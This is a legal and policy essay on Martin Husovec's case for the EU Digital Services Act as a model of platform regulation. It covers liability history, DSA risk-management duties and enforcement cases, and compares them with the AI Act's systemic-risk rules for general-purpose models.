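# Martin Husovec's case for the EU Digital Services Act as a model, and how far it applies to AI

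## From limits on liability to duties of care

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's general law on online services that carry other people's material, such as social networks, marketplaces, app stores and web hosts. The EU adopted it in October 2022, and it has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Martin Husovec, an associate professor of law at the London School of Economics (LSE), wrote one of the leading books on it. According to LSE, he has been training officials from Europe's regulators since it was adopted.

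In *Rising Above Liability* (2023), an article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Husovec argues that other democracies could borrow the DSA's principles, if not its wording. By his account, legislatures had for about twenty-five years dealt with online services mainly by setting out when a service would not be liable for what its users did. The DSA keeps those limits and adds a separate set of duties. Husovec calls it the first comprehensive attempt at a "second generation" of internet rules.

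The article is about user-generated content, meaning the text, images, video or listings that users supply and a service stores or spreads. Its introduction does not mention artificial intelligence, and the only AI product in the article is TrollWall, a start-up's machine-learning tool that helps people who run social media pages filter comments. AI governance does not appear in the titles on Husovec's *CV & Research* page either. Anyone who treats the DSA as a model for AI law is extending his argument to systems he did not write about, and has to show that his reasons still hold for them.

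### The first generation

Intermediary liability is a service's legal responsibility for unlawful things its users say or do through it. In the mid-1990s it was unclear how far this responsibility extended online, and three statutes eventually settled the question for much of the world.

The earliest is section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to make services liable for illegal posts they knew about, and that broad reading still stands. A service can leave a defamatory post up after the victim complains without owing the victim anything. *From the DMCA to the DSA* (Quintais 2024) lists exceptions to the immunity for federal criminal law, copyright and the privacy of electronic communications.

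Copyright got its own rule two years later, in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A 1995 White Paper from the Clinton administration had treated providers, even companies that merely sold internet access, as strictly liable for their users' copying, regardless of what they knew or how careful they had been. Alarmed telecommunications firms negotiated with the content industries for three months, overseen by a Senate committee chairman. They agreed on conditional immunity, also called a safe harbour, under which a hosting service keeps its protection only if it acts once it knows of infringing material. Companies that only carry data got broader protection because they are further from what users do.

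The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 took three exemptions from section 512 (for carrying, caching and hosting data) and applied them across every area of law, an idea it took from a German statute of 1997. Exemptions that began as a compromise over American copyright therefore came to cover defamation, hate speech and counterfeit goods in Europe. The directive also barred member states from requiring services to monitor everything their users post. According to *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice later held that a host loses the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it.

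Husovec argues that the internet runs globally on the model of section 512, not the better-known section 230. Many countries could not constitutionally accept section 230's broader immunity. In Europe, he says, leaving victims without a remedy in cases like *Zeran* would violate the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Why limit liability, and why that stopped being enough

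Husovec uses the example of a printer to explain the case for limiting liability. A printer who was strictly liable for every customer's job would have to read and vet every page. Printing would become slow and expensive, and fewer people could use it to share ideas. He thinks that under the same rule online, no rational company would have offered a space for expression without putting an editor in charge of it.

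Husovec admits that the arrangement burdens victims, who have to find the material and report it, or go to the authorities, because the service does not have to look for it. He describes this as a "digital social contract" in which everyone accepts some constraint for the sake of a medium that anyone can use.

Husovec argues that conditional immunity mostly restates what ordinary liability law would have required anyway, so it is not a favour to the industry. An Advocate General of the Court of Justice shares this view. Husovec argues that legislation was still useful because it provided certainty, which brought investment. He concedes that nobody can prove what would have happened without the statutes, but he points to the European Court of Human Rights' rulings on hosts, which in his view have produced scattered special cases and no test that a company could plan around.

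The liability exemptions supplied little else. When the EU adopted its directive, less than seven percent of the world's population used the internet. By 2016, Facebook's neglect of moderation in Myanmar had exposed the dangers of under-investment in less lucrative markets, and hate speech was spreading on European social media during the migration crisis. A liability exemption determines when a service is safe from a lawsuit, but it doesn't address how the service should handle complaints, whether users can appeal, or what its design does to children. The directive left those questions to self-regulation and national experiment. Germany passed a hate speech law in 2017 and France did so in 2020, though France's Constitutional Council struck down key parts of the French law. Husovec thinks the exemptions were always meant to be incomplete, and that people who treat them as a permanent bar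 to further regulation have mistaken their purpose.

### Accountability, not liability

Most of Husovec's argument depends on the first of his five principles, accountability. He uses the word to mean answering to regulators and users for one's own failures of diligence, not for the wrongs of others.

Chapter 2 of the DSA keeps the old liability exemptions almost unchanged. A host is not liable for an illegal post if it does not know of it, or if it removes it promptly on finding out. Chapter 3 adds due diligence obligations, which concern how a service runs its systems and procedures. Every host must offer a user-friendly way to report illegal material and must explain its moderation decisions to the people they affect. Online platforms above a certain size must also hear appeals free of charge and deal with outside dispute bodies. The very largest must assess and reduce the risks that their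 services create. Under a recital to the Act, these obligations are independent of liability, so a breach of Chapter 3 has its own sanctions and does not affect the immunity in Chapter 2.

Husovec compares online services to banks. A bank is not usually liable for a client's illegal transactions, but it can be fined for lacking proper checks against money laundering, because those checks are its own responsibility. Before the DSA, courts in most areas of law could only hold an online service fully liable for its users' acts or not hold it liable at all. A separate duty of care also lets them hold the service responsible for its own failures.

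Husovec illustrates the difference with repeat copyright infringers. Suppose a video site never closes the accounts of users who keep uploading other people's songs. Under section 512(i) of the American statute, the site can lose its safe harbour and become jointly liable for what those users did, so the lack of one policy can leave it owing separate damages to every rightholder. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a thousand songs could in principle cost $150 million. Under the DSA, the same failure can breach Article 23, which regulators or private parties can enforce, but the site keeps its safe harbour. It has to fix its procedure and may pay a fine. Anyone who sues over the breach can recover only the loss that the breach itself caused, not all the loss caused by the uploader.

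The two chapters are separate, but a breach of a diligence duty can still affect liability. Husovec notes that a service may sometimes lose its immunity and breach a diligence duty over closely related harm. National courts may then take the breach as a sign that the service also fell short of the ordinary duty of care.

The American half of the example needs an update. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet access provider that had lost its safe harbour because it lacked a reasonable policy on repeat infringers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that losing the safe harbour does not in itself create liability. A provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it induced the infringement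 or tailored its service to it, and knowingly serving infringers is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, warned that access providers now have little reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions.

This tends to support Husovec's case, because a duty enforced only by the loss of an immunity weakens each time courts narrow the underlying liability. Attaching a fine to the duty itself avoids this problem. The parallel is imperfect because Cox only carries data, and Husovec and Jennifer Urban, a law professor at Berkeley, point out in Quintais's collection that the DSA's rule on repeat infringers does not cover such companies.

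### The road not taken

The EU could have made immunity conditional on the duties in Chapter 3, so that a service that broke any of them would lose its immunity. The European Parliament pushed hard for this during the negotiations. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act already works in a similar way. It protects an intermediary only if it observes due diligence and follows any guidelines the central government prescribes. In the United States, the law professor Danielle Citron has proposed narrowing section 230 and making it subject to duties of care, which agencies could then define in more detail.

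Husovec thinks this approach would effectively nullify the immunity. Each added duty creates another way to lose it, and the DSA has dozens, some of them deliberately vague, such as the requirement that decisions be "timely" and "diligent". A company could be sued over its users' defamation because it filed an unrelated transparency report late. Large services could not be confident that they were still protected, which would put them back in the position of the printer.

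This objection is persuasive against the Parliament's version, which made compliance with a whole regulatory code a condition of immunity, but less so against conditions in general. Section 512 has always attached several conditions to its safe harbour, including a repeat-infringer policy, and Husovec himself regards that statute as a success. A few clear conditions evidently do not destroy an immunity. Citron's proposal falls somewhere between the Parliament's version and Section 512, and how far the objection applies to it would depend on what the agencies wrote.

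### The other four principles

Horizontal rules set one baseline for all areas of law. Where standards differ, claimants use whichever law makes removal easiest. For example, some American doctors asked patients to sign over the copyright in future reviews, because a copyright complaint gets a bad review removed when a defamation complaint often would not. A regulator with a broad mandate also has to weigh hate speech that services miss against lawful speech they wrongly delete.

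Urban (2023), in the foreword to the journal issue, summarises an objection to this breadth from Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard Law School, who argues that regulators wrote with a few giant companies in mind and that the resulting duties fit services like Wikipedia badly.

The principle of shared burden is that everyone, including victims, does something to reduce harm. Husovec compares it to the old rule that an injured person who was careless recovers less in damages. Platforms can do a lot about online scams, for example, but part of the risk depends on how wary users are. He fears that protecting people from all their own carelessness makes them more careless.

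That reasoning applies only to risks users can control, because it is unfair to make them bear others. Husovec wants services to empower users by giving them more choices about lawful but divisive material, such as nudity or vulgarity. A service that makes those choices itself should take more responsibility for the results.

Ecosystem solutions involve parties that the first generation of rules mostly ignored. Under the DSA, platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with proven expertise in spotting illegal content, and the largest platforms must give approved researchers access to data. The law can encourage such groups but cannot create them, and Husovec accepts that without them the DSA's promises may go unfulfilled.

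### Can other countries borrow it?

Husovec hopes that the five principles can start "a dialogue between liberal democracies". Europeans once simplified an American statute and scaled it up, so perhaps others can now do the same with a European one. He grants that some of the Digital Services Act's solutions may be "too European" for other countries to adopt.

In *When the Digital Services Act Goes Global*, an article in the same issue, Anupam Chander (2023) worries about who else might copy the DSA. Irene Roche Laguna, a European Commission official who helped design the DSA, had asked at the symposium behind the issue what Vladimir Putin would do with such a law, and said she hoped it would pass this "Putin Test". Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, applies the test by imagining the DSA copied into Russian law.

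Chander concentrates on the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that each member state must appoint. The Coordinator selects the trusted flaggers, certifies the dispute bodies and decides which researchers get access to data. It can also inspect a company's premises, impose fines of up to six percent of worldwide annual turnover and ask a court to suspend a service temporarily. A partisan Coordinator could choose flaggers who report the opposition's posts as illegal, and researchers whose studies suit the government. Chander recalls that in 2021 Apple and Google removed an app made by supporters of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after the authorities threatened to arrest their local staff. That year Nigeria also banned Twitter for deleting its president's tweets.

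Neither government needed a DSA to do that, so the episodes are better evidence of the governments' motives than of what the statute would add. Chander himself praises much of the law and notes that it gives authorities no direct power to order content removed. He worries that countries copying the text will lack the courts and habits that restrain its use in Europe.

Chander made a sharper point about the first principle at the symposium. According to notes by Tushnet (2023), in *27th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Symposium*, he granted that the line between safe harbour and liability might hold for a single piece of content, but said that fines of six percent of turnover are a very substantial liability regime in the hands of the state. Husovec plays this down when he says that accountable platforms face only enforcement to bring them into compliance. Relying on a regulator instead of private lawsuits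 protects services from a flood of claims, but it also makes the whole model depend on the regulator's good faith.

That dependence is debated inside the EU. An audience member asked what would stop Hungary's government, then led by Viktor Orbán, from abusing these powers. Chander urged caution, because the DSA repeatedly defers to national law on what counts as illegal. The moderator, Martin Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam, said the risk was real but that no national government can rewrite an EU regulation.

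The two scholars are partly answering different questions, since Husovec offers principles to liberal democracies and Chander imagines an autocrat using the full text. They agree that the law needs institutions it cannot provide. The law is also unlikely to spread far through business practice alone. In 2024, Husovec and Urban expected its most ambitious parts to have only a modest effect abroad unless other countries passed similar laws.

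The dialogue in the United States has since turned to defending the DSA. In September 2025, Husovec and more than 30 other scholars wrote to the U.S. House of Representatives and the European Commission to answer charges that the DSA is a tool of censorship, according to LSE's *Martin Husovec leads two open letters to the U.S. House of Representatives* (2025).

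## How the DSA makes the largest services manage risk

Husovec sorts the DSA's due diligence obligations into two pillars. The first, fair process in content moderation, covers how a service decides to remove, restrict or demote what users post, and how it treats the people affected. The second, risk management, covers the design of the service, including its recommendation algorithms and advertising.

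Duties under both pillars grow with size. Even a company that only carries data must have clear terms and a contact point. Online platforms, meaning hosts whose main business is spreading users' material to the public, must also protect minors and avoid manipulative design (dark patterns). Marketplaces must check who their traders are. Firms with fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from most of the platform rules.

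The DSA places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates once they average 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Revenue is not a criterion, so the Commission's first list, in April 2023, included Wikipedia as well as Facebook, TikTok and Amazon's store.

### Counting users

Applying the threshold of 45 million users requires a reliable count, and Tushnet argues that many services cannot provide one. Under the DSA, users include everyone who sees material on a platform, with or without an account, and a person with two devices counts once, so an accurate count requires tracking. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that deliberately does not track people, had to estimate its users from a survey of how often people search. Wikipedia guessed at devices per person from global figures for 2018. Tushnet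 works with the nonprofit behind Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site that gets about two billion page views a month on a budget of under $300,000 a year. The site records when members log in but not when they visit.

The difficulty of counting users supports her wider objection that regulators had a few giants in mind. Most of the behaviour that worried regulators comes from companies that profit by tracking people and keeping them scrolling. A site that can't count its users because it doesn't track them probably doesn't profit this way, but it may face the same duties.

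Husovec concedes that any count of users will be approximate, and wants companies to publish their numbers and methods. The imprecision matters more for companies near the threshold, which have a motive to count low, than for the largest ones, such as Facebook, which are far above it by any count. Husovec objected when pornography sites reported surprisingly few users, and the Commission later designated several of them.

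### Fair process and "process theatre"

Under the first pillar, companies may ban any lawful material, but they must publish the rule first and apply it consistently. A user who loses an internal appeal can go to an outside dispute body, which applies only the published rules. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees but doesn't have to follow the decision.

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, calls this kind of procedure "process theatre" and compares it to bailing out a sinking ship with a teaspoon. Platforms make an enormous number of moderation decisions, and each appeal corrects only one. Douek would rather regulate the earlier choices about design and priorities that determine which mistakes a platform makes.

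Husovec gives three answers to Douek. Even a small remedy is worth having for the person whose account the platform wrongly closed. Platforms can also learn from disputes where their process is failing, and losing disputes costs them money. And for the very largest services, moderation is only one part of a wider duty to manage risk. With this last answer, Husovec largely accepts Douek's point, because he relies on the second pillar to do what the first can't.

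The second answer is weaker than it looks. Tushnet notes that more than two-thirds of the appeals to Meta's Oversight Board in 2022 came from the United States, Canada and Europe, which did not reflect where Meta's users live. A platform that learns from appeals therefore learns mostly from the kinds of people who file them. Tushnet adds that the DSA requires the same process for deleting a one-word comment as for deleting an hour-long video. A company can avoid the expense of that process by dropping its rules against nasty but lawful material.

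A public database in which platforms must record the reasons for their moderation decisions provides better evidence of learning. In *Unpacking the Principles of the Digital Services Act with Martin Husovec*, Husovec told Justin Hendrix (2024) that the database is quite imperfect, but that researchers have already used it to show how much platforms differ in speed and reliance on automation.

### The yearly cycle

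The second pillar works as a cycle that each very large service goes through every year.

Article 34 requires the company to assess the systemic risks that arise from its service's design, operation and use. It lists four groups of risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company has to consider how its recommender systems, moderation, terms and advertising affect each group. It must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

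Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The company can choose from options that include redesigning features, changing the recommender system, checking users' ages and labelling deepfakes. It does not have to eliminate the risk, which is in keeping with Husovec's principle of shared burden. In a serious crisis, Article 36 lets the Commission demand specific action.

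Article 37 adds an independent audit. The auditor checks compliance with all the due diligence obligations and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The company pays for the audit, so to limit the conflict of interest, the DSA bars auditors who have recently sold the company other services related to the audit and forbids fees that depend on the result.

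Three shorter articles support the risk-management cycle. The service must offer users at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling them (Article 38), keep a public archive of its advertisements (Article 39), and have a compliance department independent of its commercial operations (Article 41).

Article 40 opens a service's data to regulators and to approved researchers who study systemic risks. Husovec told Hendrix that in a field like chemicals, the state would collect and analyse the data itself. He said online speech is too politically sensitive for that, so the DSA empowers experts outside the state.

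Under Article 42, the company must publish its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and the audit report within three months of receiving that report, though it may remove confidential information. The public therefore sees the assessments late, and the first ones, from 2023, came out at the end of 2024. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching any of these duties, the same maximum that national regulators can impose.

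### Companies go first

Husovec told Hendrix that he doubts the word "systemic" means much in the DSA's term "systemic risk", because hate speech, copyright infringement and child abuse material are different social problems that no particular system connects. He takes it to mean that a company should look at how its procedures and design work in the aggregate, not at individual posts. In finance, "systemic risk" means a danger large enough to bring down a whole system, and some readers have applied that threshold to the DSA. The EU's AI Act has its own definition of the term.

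He also thinks the word matters less than people suppose. It affects which risks a company must consider, and any problem the company has already had to deal with counts as one. It does not determine what the company must do next, because existing measures may be enough. He thinks the more important question is which new features have a "critical impact", since those trigger a fresh assessment.

Husovec defends the vagueness because it puts the cost of uncertainty on the industry. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator spends millions working out good practice and then tells companies what it is. The DSA instead has companies that have dealt with these problems for years propose their own solutions, which the Commission compares and assesses. He expected the first reports to disappoint most people and thought it would be more important to see how good the reports were in three to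 five years.

Rachel Griffin, a legal scholar, criticises this approach as governing through corporate risk management. She argues that framing political disagreements as risks turns them into technical problems, which companies can then define and solve in ways that suit them. For instance, whether a news feed harms civic discourse depends on what one thinks good public debate looks like, and a compliance department has no special authority on that.

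Husovec would presumably answer that outsiders take part too. He advises companies to ask NGOs what the risks are, because a regulator would then struggle to fault them for a risk that everyone had missed. But the company still decides whom to consult and writes the first draft of the risk assessment that everyone else responds to. How serious Griffin's objection is depends on whether regulators have enough independent evidence to reject a bad assessment.

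### Who writes the house rules

Even a regulator with good evidence needs limits on what it can demand. Husovec distinguishes two approaches. Under the first, full risk management, a regulator can require anything that reduces harm, including quotas on lawful posts that it considers harmful. An influential British proposal by Lorna Woods and William Perrin treated online harm like pollution. It called for agreeing on a test, measuring the harm, making the company invest until the level falls, and then measuring again. Woods and Perrin deny that this amounts to regulating content, but Husovec is unconvinced, because much of the risk on a social network comes from what people say, and a target for reducing it can easily become a limit on speech.

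Under limited risk management, regulators may demand safer design but may not decide which lawful speech to suppress. If a kind of lawful speech proves too damaging, parliament can make it illegal. Until then, regulators should stick to measures such as giving users more choice over what they see. Husovec thinks the DSA takes this approach. He considers Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 to depart from it the most, because it lets authorities ask for the removal of some lawful material.

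He explains the difference by imagining a street protest about immigration policy, with the platform as the organisers. Stewards in red jackets work for the state and enforce the law. Stewards in blue jackets work for the organisers and enforce house rules, such as a ban on posters with profanities, meant to make families feel comfortable coming. The state can expect the blue stewards to help enforce the law, much as platforms remove illegal posts. It can also insist on safety measures, especially if the crowd is close to violence. But the red stewards can't arrest someone for breaking the profanity rule, and the state can't dictate the organisers' house rules.

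The analogy works well for bans and less well for recommendation. A social network selects which posts to show each user, whereas the organisers of a march don't choose which posters each onlooker sees. Almost any change to the network's algorithm will make some lawful posts less visible. Husovec himself cites Daphne Keller, a platform law scholar at Stanford, for the point that rules about amplification are not always neutral about content. The same measure can therefore make a service's design safer and reduce the reach of particular speech, and the analogy doesn't help us decide which kind of steward should handle it.

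Husovec reads the DSA's risk management duties as limited, but the law's text does not settle the question. Article 35 lists "adapting their terms and conditions" among the possible measures. He takes this to mean making the rules clear and predictable, but it could also allow the Commission to demand stricter ones. His stronger argument is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any restriction on speech to have a basis in law, and he thinks Article 34 is too general to provide one.

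### The record so far

In November 2025 the Commission and national regulators published their first overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks, which offers Griffin some support. In *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, Scott (2025) writes that the regulators mostly repeated what companies and outside groups had said. The companies reported child abuse material, foreign interference, counterfeit goods and scams. X reported that harassment was leading some of its users to censor themselves. Companies and civil society groups worried that recommender systems could promote harmful material to boost engagement, and the regulators noted that AI moderation could both create and reduce risks. Scott observes that two years into the regime, the regulators still depended on companies to flag problems, though they expected researchers' access to data to improve this.

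Scott also reads the overview as a political document. It presents the DSA as a protector of free expression and warns about companies that remove too much content, at a time when the US government was calling the law censorship.

*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA by July 2026. The first, €120 million against X in December 2025, was about transparency and deceptive design. The Commission objected to paid blue checkmarks that misled people about which accounts X had verified, to an inadequate archive of advertisements, and to obstacles for researchers who wanted public data. It did not rule on whether X had properly assessed or reduced its systemic risks.

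The second fine did concern a risk assessment. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess the risk of illegal products properly. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu itself, and did not properly consider whether its recommender system and paid influencers were spreading illegal goods. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive chemicals or had parts that a child could choke on.

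This case counts against the strongest version of Griffin's criticism, because the Commission gathered its own evidence and rejected Temu's first draft. But the case was unusually easy to check, since a laboratory can test a charger. Companies have more room to define the problem when the risk is damage to civic discourse, for which there is no comparable test.

AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, received the largest fine so far, €550 million, in July 2026. The European Commission faulted both how the company assessed risks and how it tried to reduce them (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress had not properly examined whether it had enough staff to review suspect products, and it had overrated its system for detecting them, according to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, a notice from a university's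 EU documentation centre. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it planned to appeal (Oelofse, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*, 2026).

Enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024 and took 19 months to reach a decision. In October 2026, it accepted Temu's plan for putting things right. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes a plan for an analysis tailored to the platform, with reliable measures of whether Temu's efforts work. Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment, which is therefore due more than two years after the case began.

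A better assessment would not by itself make the products safer. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu was also failing to reduce the risk from unsafe products. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu asked sellers for test reports on only a small share of products and often didn't check those it received. Temu had classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks.

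The Commission has made several other preliminary findings, which are not final and which companies can contest. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an overview from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes one against Meta over children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission called Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" because Meta had neglected outside evidence about how many young children use the services. In other preliminary findings, the Commission faulted pornography sites for letting users simply declare that they are adults. On 3 December 2026, it preliminarily found Meta in breach over scam advertisements, which it said had generated billions of impressions in the EU (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Husovec used scams as his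 example of a shared burden, but this finding concerns the part that Meta controls.

None of the three fines tests Husovec's line between limited and full risk management, since the two over risk concern goods that were already illegal. The preliminary findings on addictive design come closer to testing it. They challenge infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Limits on autoplay or infinite scroll would apply to every post regardless of its message, which is the kind of remedy Husovec thinks the Commission may demand. Changes to the recommendations would be harder to keep neutral about what posts say.

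## What the AI Act's risk duties share with the DSA

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also makes some companies assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it defines the term differently from the DSA. Most of the Act regulates AI by its use, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are an example.

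### Which models, and what their makers must do

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Duties to manage risk apply only to models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Finally, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

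Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). The company behind the model has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of users.

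Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, contains the details. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Under this chapter, a company sets out in advance, in a written framework, how much risk it would accept, and tests its models against that framework. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, by the time it releases the model.

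The chapter specifies four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the result as a compromise between negotiators who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights. Companies still have to look for other risks, including risks to rights. Of the four specified risks, only manipulation overlaps much with the DSA.

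### What is in force

These duties have applied since August 2025. But the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, access models to test them, and require changes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

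On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models have systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

The AI Omnibus amendments left these duties in place. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent.

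### The two regimes compared

| | DSA: very large platforms and search engines | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute; or a Commission decision |
| What the company assesses | The design, operation and use of a service | The development, release and use of a model |
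| Risks covered | Illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, if the risk is specific to advanced capabilities; the Code specifies four |
| Outside audit | Every year, at the company's expense | None in the Act; the Code calls for outside evaluators in some cases |
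| Researchers' access | Approved researchers can obtain data | No equivalent right |
| Publication | Risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit report, with confidential parts removed | Reports go to the AI Office; the Code asks for public summaries only where they help to assess or reduce risk |
| Regulator | European Commission | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

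The AI Act and the DSA both leave the first decisions about risk to the company. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, treats them as a single regulatory approach, in which companies choose which risks to reduce and how, while the Commission supervises. He relies on Husovec for the DSA part of this reading.

The laws differ most in who can check a company's work. Under the DSA, auditors, researchers and anyone who reads the published reports can do so, yet regulators still depended heavily on companies to flag problems in 2025. Under the AI Act, most of the checking falls to one office, so Griffin's worry that companies will define risks to suit themselves applies more strongly.

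The AI Office has the power to test a model itself, much as the Commission had Temu's chargers tested, but it needs people who can do it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

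Some of the secrecy is justified, because a report that explains how a model could help someone make a weapon would be dangerous to publish. But that doesn't justify keeping out vetted researchers, since the DSA already lets them work with sensitive data under conditions.

### How much the AI Act borrowed

The best evidence that the AI Act borrowed from the DSA is *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer's analysis of the political deal that negotiators reached in December 2023. Kutterer writes that the rules for models "leaned on" elements of the DSA and of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on dominant platforms. The structure follows the DSA, with general duties for everyone and heavier ones for a top tier. The right to contest a designation is closer to the DMA, because under the DSA a company has to go to court to challenge its designation. This is an expert's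 reading of the deal, not a statement by the people who wrote the law.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform is presumed to meet the Act's risk duties if the platform complies with the DSA's, unless the model creates significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover. Lawmakers evidently treated the DSA as an existing law that the AI Act had to fit around, rather than as a template.

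The drafts suggest that lawmakers considered a trigger like the DSA's and moved away from it. The European AI Forum, an industry group, states in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) that Spain, then holding the presidency of the Council of the EU, proposed three tiers in October 2023. One tier depended on training compute and another on how many business or retail users a system had. In the final Act, user numbers appear only among the criteria for designating models individually. A December draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), still defined a systemic risk as one with a significant market impact due to the model's reach *and* with harmful effects. The final definition replaces "and" with "or", so a model with few users can qualify.

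The Commission raised the possibility of third-party audits for the upper tier during the talks, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), but Article 55 does not require them either.

Kutterer traces the AI Act's compute threshold to AI governance research rather than the DSA. That research includes a prominent July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 operations as a simple test for dangerous capabilities. Negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26.

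Other evidence shows only that people noticed the similarity. During the talks, Gulf News called the plan "a similar tiered approach" to the DSA. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the think tank Bruegel, recommended much lighter duties for models that were not "systemically important" and cited the DSA as a precedent. Lawmakers may have acted on this recommendation, but it is not evidence that they did.

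### Which law identifies systemic risk better?

Hacker and colleagues argue that the older law does the better job. They compare definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and draw four criteria from them:

- **Scale and scope:** the harm affects a large part of a system.
- **Collective harm:** the damage to society or its institutions exceeds the sum of the injuries to individuals.
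- **Irreversibility:** the harm may be impossible to undo.
- **Complexity:** connections within the system let failures spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

They describe four levels at which such risks can arise. A single model that many businesses depend on can fail. Several models can fail together, perhaps because companies trained them on similar data. A model and a platform can create a risk together, as when Grok produced sexualised images in large numbers on X. Finally, an institution can build a model into high-stakes decisions, such as where to send police. The AI Act mainly addresses the capabilities of individual models, whereas research on financial risk has long focused on how failures spread between banks.

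They object mainly to the word "specific" in Article 3(65). They reluctantly conclude that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. This leaves out any danger that old and new models share equally, however serious. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even if it is no safer, whereas a platform stays under the DSA's heaviest duties for as long as it has enough users. Unlike the DSA, the AI Act also requires an effect on the EU market, which is an awkward way to describe harm to someone's dignity or to democratic debate.

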